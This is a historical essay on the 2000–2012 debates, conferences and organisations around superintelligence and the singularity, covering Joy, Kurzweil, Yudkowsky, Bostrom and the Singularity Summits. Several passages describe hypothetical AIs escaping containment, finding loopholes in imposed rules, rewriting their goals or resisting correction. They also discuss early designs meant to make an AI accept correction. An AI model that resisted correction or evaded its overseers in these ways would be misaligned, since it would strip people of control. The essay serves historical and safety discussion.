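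To quantify the difficulty, Koza estimated that the brain has about 10¹² connections, each able to act about a thousand times a second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations a second. This is between Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ and Nick Bostrom's of 10¹⁷. Koza called 10¹⁵ operations a "brain-second". His programs had begun to match human designers, for instance by reinventing patented circuits, when he gave them between one and three brain-seconds each. If one small circuit takes that much computation, evolving a whole mind would take enormously more. Kurzweil pointed out that a developer has to do this computation only once, because the finished program can be copied any number of times.

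Moravec expected machine intelligence to advance through robots. In the transcript of his talk published by organism.earth, he says that a computer running a billion instructions a second is about equal to a guppy, and that this was enough for a machine to map a room in three dimensions. He predicted a robot vacuum cleaner that could map a house before 2010. A general-purpose household robot as capable as a lizard might follow as early as 2010, with one like a mouse about ten years later and robots that could reason after that. He thought the whole development would take thirty or forty years. Robot vacuum cleaners did go on sale in that decade, although most early models navigated by bumping into things, and the general-purpose robot did not arrive when he predicted.

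Kelly was the only speaker to answer the title question word by word, and his answer was "no way". He said in his talk (Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*) that species rarely replace one another and that new ones usually fit in among those already there. He held up a pocket calculator, which was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room but worried nobody. He expected millions of different artificial minds, each good at something, with people free to do whatever they liked.

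The calculator illustrates well how uneven machine abilities can be, but it is a weaker reason for reassurance, because it has no goals and can do only arithmetic. Kelly gave no reason why one of his millions of minds could not be better than people at most things. His biological argument was also too comforting, since people have driven many species to extinction.

At the Stanford symposium, someone asked whether a computer from 2000 could run an intelligent program from the future, even very slowly. Kurzweil and Moravec seemed to think it could not. The discussion continued on the Extropians mailing list, where one member saw no use in a mind that ran a million times slower than a person. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Hofstadter Symposium*, answered that it would do "a great deal of good", because it could rewrite its own source code and would run faster on next year's machines. At the time, he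 still wanted to hasten the development of self-improving AI.

### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy had come to Stanford with the opposite message. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were threatening to make people an endangered species. He dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after they had both spoken at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. Joy's own account is unusually good evidence that a conference changed somebody's mind, but Telecosm was not a transhumanist event, and it left him alarmed. He first set out his concerns in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000).

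His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, expensive laboratories, so few groups can build them.
2. The new technologies depend mostly on knowledge, which spreads easily, so small groups or even individuals could eventually use them to kill on a huge scale.
3. Engineered germs, tiny machines and robots might all be able to copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a self-copying weapon or accident can keep spreading.
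4. Defences are likely to come too late, or to be dangerous themselves.
5. The only realistic protection is "relinquishment", which means agreeing not to develop the most dangerous technologies and not to pursue some of the knowledge behind them.

He cited the United States giving up biological weapons, and the treaties that followed, as a precedent. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. At Stanford he said little about how relinquishment would work.

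Superintelligence was only one of the dangers Joy described, and most of his case was about what malicious or careless people might do with new tools. Vernor Vinge, by contrast, had argued in 1993 that superhuman machines would escape control whatever their makers intended. Both men thought the technology would be hard to contain, but Vinge concluded that a ban would merely let someone else build it first, while Joy thought that people had to try one.

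Moravec sided with Vinge. He argued that if the technologies needed no special materials and worked on a small scale, as Joy himself said, the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero". Companies that automated would keep driving out those that did not. Moravec expected society to respond to new threats as a body responds to germs. He gave the example of dynamite, which anyone can learn to make and which society has survived. A man-made disease might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would then work on a cure as had created the disease.

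If Moravec was right that nobody could stop the technology, relinquishment fails as a policy, but the danger is just as great. His comparison with an immune system also assumes that there will be survivors and that they will have time to respond. That is plausible for a disease that spreads slowly enough to study, but much less reassuring about a hostile superintelligence, which would be more capable than the defenders, however many there were.

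Merkle argued against relinquishment because without research people would not know what they were talking about, "bad guys" would get the technology anyway, and it could save lives. He wanted to find out first whether nanotechnology would favour attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles once did. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured. Merkle replied, "I'm not sure", and Slashdot reported the answer as an embarrassment.

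A reader who had been in the hall disagreed in the comments. He said Joy had asked the audience to vote on nanotechnology, and about half thought it favoured attack and a third defence. When Merkle asked who wanted more study, over two thirds raised their hands. Merkle's uncertainty was reasonable, but it does not settle the argument in his favour. If the research that would answer the question also makes the weapon possible, it matters a great deal who does that research and under what controls.

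Holland took a middle position. He said that regulators and public discussion had helped contain the dangers created by the wartime atomic bomb project, and that the main thing was to avoid irreversible mistakes. Kurzweil first mocked Joy by reading out an invented press release in which Joy stopped all his work on computers because it might harm the world. Half an hour later, near the end, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive and that some caution was wise, which was the closest thing to a change of position recorded that afternoon.

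Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, later replied to Joy in *Technology Review*, and nanotechnologists shared his reply through the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He wrote that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge in advance which inventions to give up. He also doubted that faster chips would become smarter ones. His first argument also counts against promises of safety, since people who cannot foresee harm cannot rule it out.

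Accounts differ on how much Joy's warning affected the audience. In *Hofstadter Symposium*, Davis (2000) told the Extropians list that the audience forgot Joy's "gloom-and-doom message" the moment he stopped speaking. The Ceptual Institute's reporter, who sympathised with Joy, saw a crowd surround Joy in the hallway for most of an hour. Hofstadter told the same reporter that he had heard nothing new.

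The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years and directed readers to the recordings. The event's clearest achievement was probably to give the subject a serious hearing at a leading university. Hofstadter later spoke at the first Singularity Summit in 2006.

### "Confronting Singularity"

Seven weeks later, from 19 to 21 May, the Foresight Institute gathered its larger donors, whom it called Senior Associates, in Palo Alto. It called the weekend "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity", after Eric Drexler's 1986 book. In *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, Grigg (2000) copied to the Extropians list a notice that advertised Drexler, Joy and Marvin Minsky. *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Registration Information*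 (2000) lists the ticket price as $395, $495 or $595, depending on how early people registered. The members' price for the 1997 Extro conference had been about half that. Technanogy, a nanotechnology investment company, sponsored the event in Palo Alto.

The organisers wanted no "talking heads", so they followed a method called PatchWorks, which the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Process Description* (2000) explains. Groups of 5 to 50 people worked on a question, in at least a dozen parallel tracks. In each group, a volunteer called the "Memetic Engineer" wrote down the results and took them to a central team, which passed them to later groups to criticise or extend. Anyone could propose a new session. The aim was a set of recommendations for Foresight and for society.

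The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity" Expanded Topics List* (2000) contains more than sixty topics, including private digital money, wearable computers and how to start afresh in Tonga with fewer regulations. About five deal directly with intelligent machines, and roughly twice as many deal with nanotechnology.

Peter Voss, who had sat on the AI panel at Extro 3, ran the session "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". He asked the group to assume that an AI with human-level intelligence, understanding and self-awareness was possible and likely to arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. He reasoned that such an AI could redesign itself better than people could. It would raise its own intelligence and could rewrite its primary goals. It might act directly or persuade people to act for it, and he found it hard to see how anyone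 could contain or outwit it.

Voss proposed to work out what such a machine would want by putting himself "in the AI's shoes" and asking which values a rational machine would arrive at, and how its surroundings or built-in motives might shape them. He stated the problem clearly for the time, but did not address Bostrom's 1998 objection that greater intelligence gives a machine no reason to replace its original goals with better ones. If Bostrom was right, what the machine wants depends on the goals its makers give it.

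Josh Hall, a nanotechnologist, addressed the matter in a session on "Machine Rights". He thought that building "hyperintelligent superhuman sociopaths" would be stupid, and that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not prevent it. He argued that a superintelligence would find the loopholes in any rules imposed on it, just as corporations hire clever people to get round the tax laws. He concluded that its makers had to give it a sense of right and wrong that it would still endorse once it was wiser than they were. Hall admitted that nobody could yet say what ethics was, let alone program it.

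The notes from Bostrom's session on robotics include the question of whether self-improvement would run away or meet diminishing returns, which Robin Hanson had pressed on Vinge two years earlier. Hanson's own session was on whether economic growth could speed up dramatically. Voss returned to argue against the hope that people could keep up with AI by moving their minds into computers. He thought copying a brain would probably require superhuman intelligence, so AI would come first.

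The topics list was a plan, with many names marked as tentative. Brian Atkins, a member of the Extropians list, posted the fullest account of the weekend a week after the gathering opened. In *Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Atkins (2000) called the gathering "great" for networking, funding and meeting people he knew by name, but disappointing as a place to learn. He found the group discussions noisy, chaotic and familiar, and thought most participants knew less about the singularity than he did. Very few, he reported, wanted to speed it up. Minsky and Kurzweil did not appear, and Foresight seemed to him to be focused only on nanotechnology.

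Atkins judged the event as an enthusiast, so by "conservative" he may only have meant that other people were more careful. His complaint about the discussions is easier to accept, since dozens of small groups were bound to spend much of their time on introductions.

### The founding of the Singularity Institute

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Atkins and Atkins's future wife Sabine founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Atkinses provided the early money and Yudkowsky, who was 20, did the research. The institute's purpose was to build an AI that could improve itself and so bring about the singularity sooner. Yudkowsky also explained his ideas in person that year, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, heard one of his talks.

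Atkins and Yudkowsky already belonged to the same mailing list, so they did not need the Foresight gathering two months earlier to introduce them, though one founder praised it as a place to find people and funding, and Grigg had expected Yudkowsky to be there. Atkins did not mention plans for an institute in his report. He did write that hardly anyone in Palo Alto shared his wish to accelerate the singularity and that Foresight would not branch out into AI, which would be a good reason to start his own organisation.

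The gathering came before the institute and may have helped the founders decide to start it. There is no good evidence that it caused the founding, and the case for the mailing list is stronger.

### Extro 5 and the "counter-offensive"

The new Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net and three companies sponsored Extro 5, which took place in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001. Kurzweil gave the keynote, "The Singularity Is Near", four years before he published a book with that title. The archived programme has 15 items, including the keynote and the banquet speech, and three of them were about superintelligence. The first four Extro conferences together had only three items that were plainly about AI.

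One of the three was the panel "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg, Michael Korns and John Smart. Earlier panels had asked when superintelligence would come and whether it would come suddenly. This panel's title implied that people had to ensure a friendly outcome. Another panel asked whether superintelligences would converge or diverge.

The organisers were mainly concerned with critics of technology. The Extropy Institute described Extro 5 as part of a strategy for a "cultural counter-offensive" against them. Its list of opponents included Prince Charles, who disliked genetically engineered food, and the bioethicist Daniel Callahan, who wanted research on extending life to become socially unacceptable. It also listed Joy, for proposing to limit research and, in the institute's view, free speech. The institute considered their messages anything from "innocently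 mistaken to ethically abhorrent". A panel on "Bioconservatives and Technophobes" had five speakers, one billed as "Luddite Tracker", and Natasha Vita-More introduced a new campaign group, the Progress Action Coalition.

The institute acknowledged that AI and the other technologies had dangers, and it promised to look for problems in advance. Yudkowsky and Joy both thought that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity, but the programme put their warnings on different sides. Yudkowsky wanted to build the right machine first, which suited a conference in favour of progress, while Joy wanted people to stop. The audience had come to resist calls for restraint, so it was unlikely to ask whether Yudkowsky's argument might also support a delay.

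The counter-offensive continued with little attention to AI. The institute's next large event, in February 2004, was a two-week online debate about a report from President Bush's bioethics council.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky had declared his allegiance to the singularity over humanity. By about 2003 he believed that a superintelligence would be fatal by default. The change came in stages, and he described it in a series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008.

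His 1998 argument had depended on there being moral truths for a superintelligence to discover. Around 2000 he began to plan for the possibility that there were none. A machine built to look for the meaning of life would then have nothing to guide it, so he needed a fallback set of goals that people could give it directly.

The fallback soon became the main project. Once he tried to specify the goals, he saw that a machine would not fill in the gaps as a person would. People share evolved feelings such as sympathy and resentment, so they tend to expect these in any mind. An AI has only what its design produces, so it would not rebel out of wounded pride or be kind out of fellow feeling.

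He set out the results in *Creating Friendly AI*, a document of well over 200 pages that bears the date 15 June 2001, the opening day of Extro 5. It rejected the idea of keeping a hostile machine in check with rules, because a cleverer mind would find a way round them. Vinge and Hall had said much the same. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that had no wish to get round anything, and he proposed several features to achieve this:

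- The AI would treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what they meant, which could be mistaken. It would then welcome a correction as better information.
- It would also allow for mistakes in its own design, by asking whether its programmers had really intended the code that made it think as it did.
- If it suddenly began to improve much faster, it would pause and let the programmers check it.

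The first idea is the most important. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change it, because it would then achieve less of that goal. An AI that is unsure what its goal should be has a reason to accept correction. But if the programmers make a mistake in how the AI works out what they meant, it may misinterpret their corrections too. Yudkowsky later declared the document obsolete.

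In 2001 he still wanted to reach the singularity quickly, but with more care. In the last stage, over the next two years or so, he stopped thinking of an AI as a kind of person and began to think of it as a process that steers the world towards whatever its goals specify. Very few possible goals leave room for human beings, and a powerful process pursuing any of the others would use up what people need to live. The programmers' good intentions would not change this, and a design that is nearly right may still be deadly. He concluded that his earlier plan might have killed everyone if it had worked, and haste, which had been the whole point of the institute, now looked like the most dangerous policy available.

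He says he reached this view mainly by working on the design problem. He had already written it down before he presented it at Extro 5.

### Bostrom's ranking of the ways to die out

A meeting contributed more clearly to Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks*, which appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) records a talk with that title at another Foresight gathering, in Palo Alto from 20 to 22 April 2001. The title lists the four categories in Bostrom's paper, where he thanked an audience at the gathering, Atkins for comments and Joy for discussions. The audience heard the argument almost a year before it was published and had a chance to improve it.

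Bostrom sorted existential risks as follows:

- bangs, in which a sudden disaster causes extinction
- crunches, in which people survive but can never develop further
- shrieks, in which a posthuman future arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses everything people value

He listed the bangs roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, ahead of engineered disease, runaway nanotechnology and asteroids. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. He also listed a "flawed superintelligence" among the shrieks,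 this time one that survives with its makers' mistaken or selfish goals.

In 1998 Bostrom had thought that only a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values that nobody intended. He now ranked such a mistake among the likelier ways for humanity to end. He acknowledged that his ranking of the risks was guesswork and offered it as a starting point for discussion. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he did not derive that figure from anything.

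His recommendations fell between those of Joy and Merkle. He doubted that a general ban on dangerous technologies could work. Instead he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down harmful technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. That requires knowing which are which, and Merkle had told Joy he was not sure.

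## 2003 to 2006: Accelerating Change and the first Singularity Summit

John Smart, a futurist who had sat on the panel about friendly superintelligence at Extro 5, wanted business people to join discussions of where technology was heading. Between 2003 and 2005 he held three conferences at Stanford University. In 2006 one of his former colleagues helped fill Stanford's largest auditorium for the first Singularity Summit.

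### The Accelerating Change conferences

Smart ran a small educational charity in Los Angeles, the Institute for Accelerating Change, which had become the Acceleration Studies Foundation by 2004. The institute announced 24 speakers and 250 attendees for its first conference, from 12 to 14 September 2003, with tickets at $395, or $150 for students (Institute for Accelerating Change, 2003). Smart believed that change speeds up in every complex system, including ecosystems and societies, and that too few people understood this. Superintelligence was one of many topics, alongside venture capital, social software and world peace.

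The organisers described the event differently to different audiences. Tyler Emerson, the institute's vice president, advertised it on SL4, Eliezer Yudkowsky's mailing list, as *The World's First Singularity Conference* and offered a $50 discount (Emerson, 2003). He did not use that title for the general public. The word "singularity" appeared once in the press release he pasted below the advertisement, in the description of a talk by the AI developer Ben Goertzel.

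The business people who spoke included the chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, the publisher Tim O'Reilly, a senior vice president of the speech-recognition company Nuance and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson also spoke. Ray Kurzweil was due to appear by three-dimensional video link and defend his forecasts against the biologist Michael Denton and Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of Moore's law. The link failed, and someone in the audience called out that technology was decelerating. The three men still argued, largely about each other's graphs.

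Business involvement in the conference grew in 2004. The software company SAP was the lead sponsor, and Mark Finnern, an SAP employee, produced the conference with Smart, according to the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Conference Producers* (2004). The three debates in the foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004 Debates* (2004) were about surveillance, real money in online games, and whether clever interfaces weaken their users' abilities. None was about machines overtaking people. The closest thing was a warning from Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, that people in computing had begun to sound religious.

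AI returned as a main theme, together with intelligence amplification, at Accelerating Change 2005, held from 16 to 18 September. KurzweilAI's *Accelerating Change 2005 focuses on AI and IA* (2005) announced 51 speakers and presenters. The Acceleration Studies Foundation expected 300 attendees and offered readers of its *Accelerating Change 2005 kicks off in 10 days* (2005) tickets at $400. That was cheap for a technology conference; by the foundation's own comparison, Telecosm, where Bill Joy had met Kurzweil, cost $1,495 in 2004.

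Vernor Vinge spoke about hard and soft takeoffs. Another speaker's blog post, *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), reports that Vinge defined a soft takeoff as one gradual enough for humanity to adjust. In his outline, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge also included a route to superhuman intelligence that was not among the four he listed in 1993. He suggested that large numbers of small computers, spread through the physical world, might together become more capable than people.

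Smart therefore did bring executives to meetings where people discussed superintelligence, but most of the executives talked about their own products and markets. They were not the first executives to take part, since Joy, also of Sun, had debated the subject at Stanford in 2000. The conferences' most traceable effect was on who ran and spoke at the next one, the Singularity Summit. Emerson became executive director of the Singularity Institute, and of the 13 speakers announced for the summit, five had been on the 2003 programme and a sixth was Smart.

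### Kurzweil's argument from exponential trends

The first 250 people at the 2005 conference were to get a signed advance copy of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book became the best-known statement of the idea. Its central argument has five steps:

1. People use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil called this the law of accelerating returns.
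2. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century, through the series of technologies that he had described in 2000.
3. If this continues, $1,000 will buy as much computing power as a human brain has by about 2020.
4. Brain scanning is improving exponentially too, so engineers will learn how the brain works and copy its methods in software.
5. Machines will pass for human in conversation by 2029 and will keep improving. By 2045 they will be so far ahead of all human brains combined that life will change beyond recognition.

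In *Reinventing Humanity*, a summary of the book, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that people do not see this coming because few take the quickening pace of innovation into account. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. One of his favourite examples was the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its planned fifteen years, scientists had finished about 1 per cent of the work, and the project looked like a failure. But 1 per cent is only seven doublings from 100 per cent, and they finished on time.

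The genome is a favorable example because its total length was known and people could measure how much had been sequenced. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much of intelligence engineers have reproduced, so nobody can say how many doublings remain. The date of 2045 also depends on a threshold, the level that Kurzweil chose as high enough. The curve itself doesn't supply one, because a quantity that doubles at a steady rate has no point at which it suddenly takes off, and every stretch of its curve has the same shape.

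This makes Kurzweil's singularity quite different from I. J. Good's, which needs machines that redesign themselves. Kurzweil needs only a historical trend to continue, so he can answer Robin Hanson's objection that improvements get harder. They were getting harder throughout the century Kurzweil measured, and the trend held anyway. That defence works for hardware, where he had the data, but does little for the fourth step, which is about software. John Holland had already told him at Stanford in 2000 that software did not follow Moore's law.

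In 2020 a $1,000 computer fell well short of the 10¹⁶ operations a second that Kurzweil estimated for a brain. His forecast for 2029 has done better, because by the mid-2020s language models could pass short versions of the conversation test, although he had meant a longer and harder one. These models were trained on huge amounts of text, whereas he had expected developers to copy a scanned brain.

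The book drew attention beyond the usual audience for such ideas. *Accelerating Change Resources* (Chou, 2005), a reading list for the 2005 conference, includes a *New York Times* review that called the book "startling in scope and bravado". In July 2006 Kurzweil gave an invited talk at a symposium of senior AI researchers. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, noted his advice that success in invention depends on timing, which is why he had begun to study trends.

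### Thiel begins to fund the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky met Peter Thiel in 2005 at a dinner given by the Foresight Institute. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and was running a hedge fund, Clarium Capital. He soon began to give money to the Singularity Institute, and by October 2009 he had given more than $100,000, according to the *Forbes* article *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009). He later invested in DeepMind.

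*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, praised Emerson for turning the institute from a personal venture into a professional organisation and for winning Thiel as "an advisor and patron". Emerson wrote in to correct this, saying that Thiel had joined partly because the institute's aims impressed him and especially because of Yudkowsky's work.

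This is the clearest case so far of a meeting that led to money, since the gifts followed an introduction. But the meeting was a private dinner, and Emerson's explanation suggests that the introduction would have achieved little without the work behind it. The Foresight Institute hosted the dinner, although Brian Atkins had complained in 2000 that the institute cared only about nanotechnology.

The blog post dates from April 2006, so Thiel became a patron before the first Singularity Summit, not because of it. His support helped make the summit possible.

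### Who organised the summit

The Singularity Summit took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, sent to the extropians' mailing list, names as host the university's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree programme on people and computers. It names six co-sponsors:

- the Singularity Institute
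- Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund
- KurzweilAI.net, Kurzweil's website
- United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company
- MINE, a San Francisco design studio
- the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student chapter of the World Transhumanist Association that two freshmen had started in 2004

Other accounts divide the credit differently. Fight Aging! called the Singularity Institute the "principal driving force" behind the summit. Emerson replied that this was partly accurate but that the summit was a Stanford event organised by the Symbolic Systems Program. But Christine Peterson, one of the speakers, credited Emerson himself with putting it together, and Kurzweil's publicist wrote that Emerson had led the effort with Kurzweil. The institute later took more of the credit. *Singularity Summit*, which it published under its new name, MIRI, lists MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the conference's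 founders and mentions Stanford only as the venue.

Most of this is consistent if Stanford supplied the hall and its name, Emerson did most of the work, and Kurzweil and Thiel contributed publicity and money. Emerson had good reason to stress Stanford's part before the event, because sceptical academics took an invitation from a university more seriously than one from a small institute that wanted to build a superintelligence.

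Admission was free, so the sponsors had to cover the costs. An event listing by michaelroyames (2006) put the seating at about 1,800. Kurzweil's publicist, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, reported more than 1,800 seats filled and another 1,000 people on the waiting list. Short Distance Ahead's *The Year Was 2006*, an essay written many years later with the help of AI, puts attendance at more than 2,000. The lower figure is safer because it comes from the day itself and matches the size of the hall. Even by that count, the audience was more than twice the size of the one at Douglas Hofstadter's symposium in 2000 and about six times what Smart had expected in 2005.

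### What the speakers disagreed about

Thiel, who played chess at master level, opened the day by talking about the game. He said people had once treated chess as a mark of great intelligence, but now that computers played it better, they had decided it could not be very important. He took this as a sign of bias against AI. He called himself a "quasi-convert" to the singularity and said he did not know whether computers would surpass people at everything.

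The programme and the keynote speaker, Kurzweil, used the word "singularity" in different senses. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog post by an audience member, quotes the programme's definition of it as an "event horizon" beyond which people's models of the future stop giving reliable answers. Kurzweil defined it as a period of very rapid and deep change, and he made many numerical forecasts about that period. One was that civilisation would be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. If the programme's definition was right, nobody could make such a forecast reliably.

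In his talk, Kurzweil asked whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. He predicted that the singularity would come at least a decade after machines could pass for human, which makes the takeoff soft. He also thought people would stay in control because they would merge with the machines. In his book he wrote that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". His optimism depends heavily on this merger, because he conceded in the same book that no purely technical safeguard could hold back a greater intelligence. He therefore has no other safeguard to rely on if machines become superintelligent while they are still separate from people.

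He also made shorter-term predictions, including that within fifteen years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. Life expectancy in the United States fell in 2021, fifteen years later.

Hofstadter spoke next and used cartoons he had drawn to try to refute the idea of moving human minds into computers, as Jurvetson reported in a blog post, *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006). Hofstadter said he would be very surprised if anything like the singularity happened within 100 to 200 years. If it did, he said, people might end up as animals in a zoo, as ants that the machines tolerated, or extinct. He complained mainly that his fellow scientists would not examine the scenario seriously enough to accept it or show what was wrong with it.

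Science and Reason thought this call for rigour was the best point of Hofstadter's talk, and saw little science in the other ideas presented. The complaint had force, since Hofstadter was still debating the same forecasts with Kurzweil six years after his own symposium. But his own estimate of 100 to 200 years was no better supported than Kurzweil's dates, because he had no theory of how hard the remaining problems were.

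Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, was well placed to answer him. He talked about Stanley, the driverless car that had won his team a 132-mile desert race in 2005. A year earlier, no entrant had completed even a tenth of the course. Thrun expected the next race to take place on city streets and advised people in Palo Alto to watch out. His talk showed how fast one part of AI was moving, but he said very little about the singularity and did not explain what this progress implied for the rest of AI.

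Bostrom's subject was AI and existential risk. The organisers had announced that he would discuss whether superintelligence would help to reduce such risks, for instance by preventing a war or a terrorist attack with nanotechnology. In 2001 he had ranked superintelligence itself among the more likely causes of extinction. Because it could both cause and prevent a catastrophe, the order in which technologies arrive is important. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology if possible, because it could help people to manage nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not help them to manage a superintelligence. That argument favours developing superintelligence sooner, but taking longer to make the AI safe lowers the risk from the AI itself, and nobody had the numbers to judge which consideration was stronger.

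At the summit, Max More asked whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom", meaning whether emotional and ethical understanding would keep up as thinking power grew. He had long been interested in the gap between cleverness and good judgement. In an earlier conversation, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he said that he first took up transhumanism after seeing how limited people are in wisdom as well as in intellect. The summit's printed programme had in effect already answered his question by defining a superintelligence as better than people at everything, including "general wisdom", but a definition cannot settle the matter. Engineers might build a machine that is far better than people at science and strategy but no wiser about what to use them for, and it would be just as dangerous whether or not it met the definition.

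Yudkowsky spoke on "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". He preferred Good's term because his argument, unlike Kurzweil's, depended on machines that improve themselves. Before the summit he had told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the result could be "very, very good" if people handled it correctly and just as bad if they did not. Kurzweil's trends leave little room for human choices to change the outcome. In Yudkowsky's view, it depends almost entirely on how the first such machine is designed, so a small group of researchers could matter enormously.

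### Doctorow, McKibben and the applause

Two speakers had more basic objections. Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist who campaigned against software that restricts what people can do with their own computers, asked whether technology would serve its users or control them. His question raises a problem for Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines. If part of a person's mind runs on a company's software, the company may influence what that person can think or remember, even if the machine has no goals of its own.

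Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, spoke from Maine on a life-size video link. In his talk, "Being good enough", he was the only speaker to reject the whole aim. He argued that people should try to live well instead of trying to live forever, and pointed out that they had become less happy over fifty years of growing wealth. A futurist blogging from the hall replied that people could pursue both aims, and that the fall in happiness might have nothing to do with technology. That reply is fair, but McKibben did not have to show that technology had made people unhappy. If decades of growth had failed to make them happier, that was already a reason to doubt promises that much more growth would.

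The audience seems to have liked the critics. According to one attendee's report in Fight Aging!'s round-up, the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views". Another attendee, an admirer of Kurzweil, was stunned by how fearful the people around him were. Both men were disappointed enthusiasts, so they may have exaggerated. Still, the free event on a university campus had clearly attracted many people who were not transhumanists, which the Extro conferences had rarely done.

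A week later, LaBlogga (2006) complained in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events* that the speakers worked in isolation, shared no vocabulary and preferred theory to action.

### How much of the day concerned risk

Eleven people gave talks, according to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. Only Bostrom's title mentions risk, though Doctorow's, "Singularity or Dark Age?", hints at it. But five of the nine questions in the press release (those for Kurzweil, Bostrom, Doctorow, Peterson and Yudkowsky) are about safety, control or how to secure a good outcome. Danger therefore came up during much of the day, but mostly in general terms. The specific worry that a machine might pursue goals its makers never intended came mainly from Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

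Three days before the summit, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also noticed in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that he could find no speaker who wanted governments to regulate intelligent machines. McKibben wanted a total ban on the new technologies. Kurzweil thought regulation would not work on AI. Yudkowsky, as Hibbard saw it, despised regulation and hoped that his institute would build a friendly AI before governments had time to react. Hibbard proposed treaties on intelligent weapons, like the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, and a public movement to support regulation. He could not understand why the organisers had left out James Hughes of the World Transhumanist Association, who would have argued for regulation. Hughes spoke at the summit the following year.

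Outsiders found the institute's position hard to understand. In the comments under the first Fight Aging! post, Kip Werking called the institute's members too confident. Michael Anissimov defended them, saying that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Werking then asked why they wanted to hasten something they expected to go wrong. He considered one possible answer, that a careful group might bring it about before a careless one did, but thought this no more likely to be right than the case for delay.

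Emerson said that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, and would build it only if the research showed that it was. Werking quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" and contained no such condition. Emerson admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date and had been written before Yudkowsky changed his mind. He hoped to revise it after the summit. Werking asked once more why the institute did not try to put off the Singularity, even for a day, if the danger was so great. Emerson thanked him for the discussion and said he looked forward to more.

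## 2007 to 2012: how the Singularity Summit was run, reported and sold

After filling Stanford's Memorial Auditorium in 2006, the Singularity Institute turned the Singularity Summit into an annual conference and ran it for six more years. The summit moved off campus, began charging admission, and usually lasted two days instead of one. The institute hoped the summit would spread the case for Friendly AI, but most of the later talks were about other things. In December 2012 the institute sold the summit and its own name.

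### Three cities

The second summit took place on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Bailey (2007) put attendance at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. That was a third of the 1,800 who attended at Stanford, and no reported figure for a later summit comes near the Stanford total.

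The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the 2008 summit in San Jose on 25 October. In 2009 the institute held the conference at the 92nd Street Y in New York. Myers reported that more than 800 people attended and that the weekend cost $498, about $100 more than Accelerating Change had cost in 2005. The summit was then held in San Francisco in August 2010, New York in October 2011 and San Francisco again in October 2012. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives the usual attendance as about 1,000.

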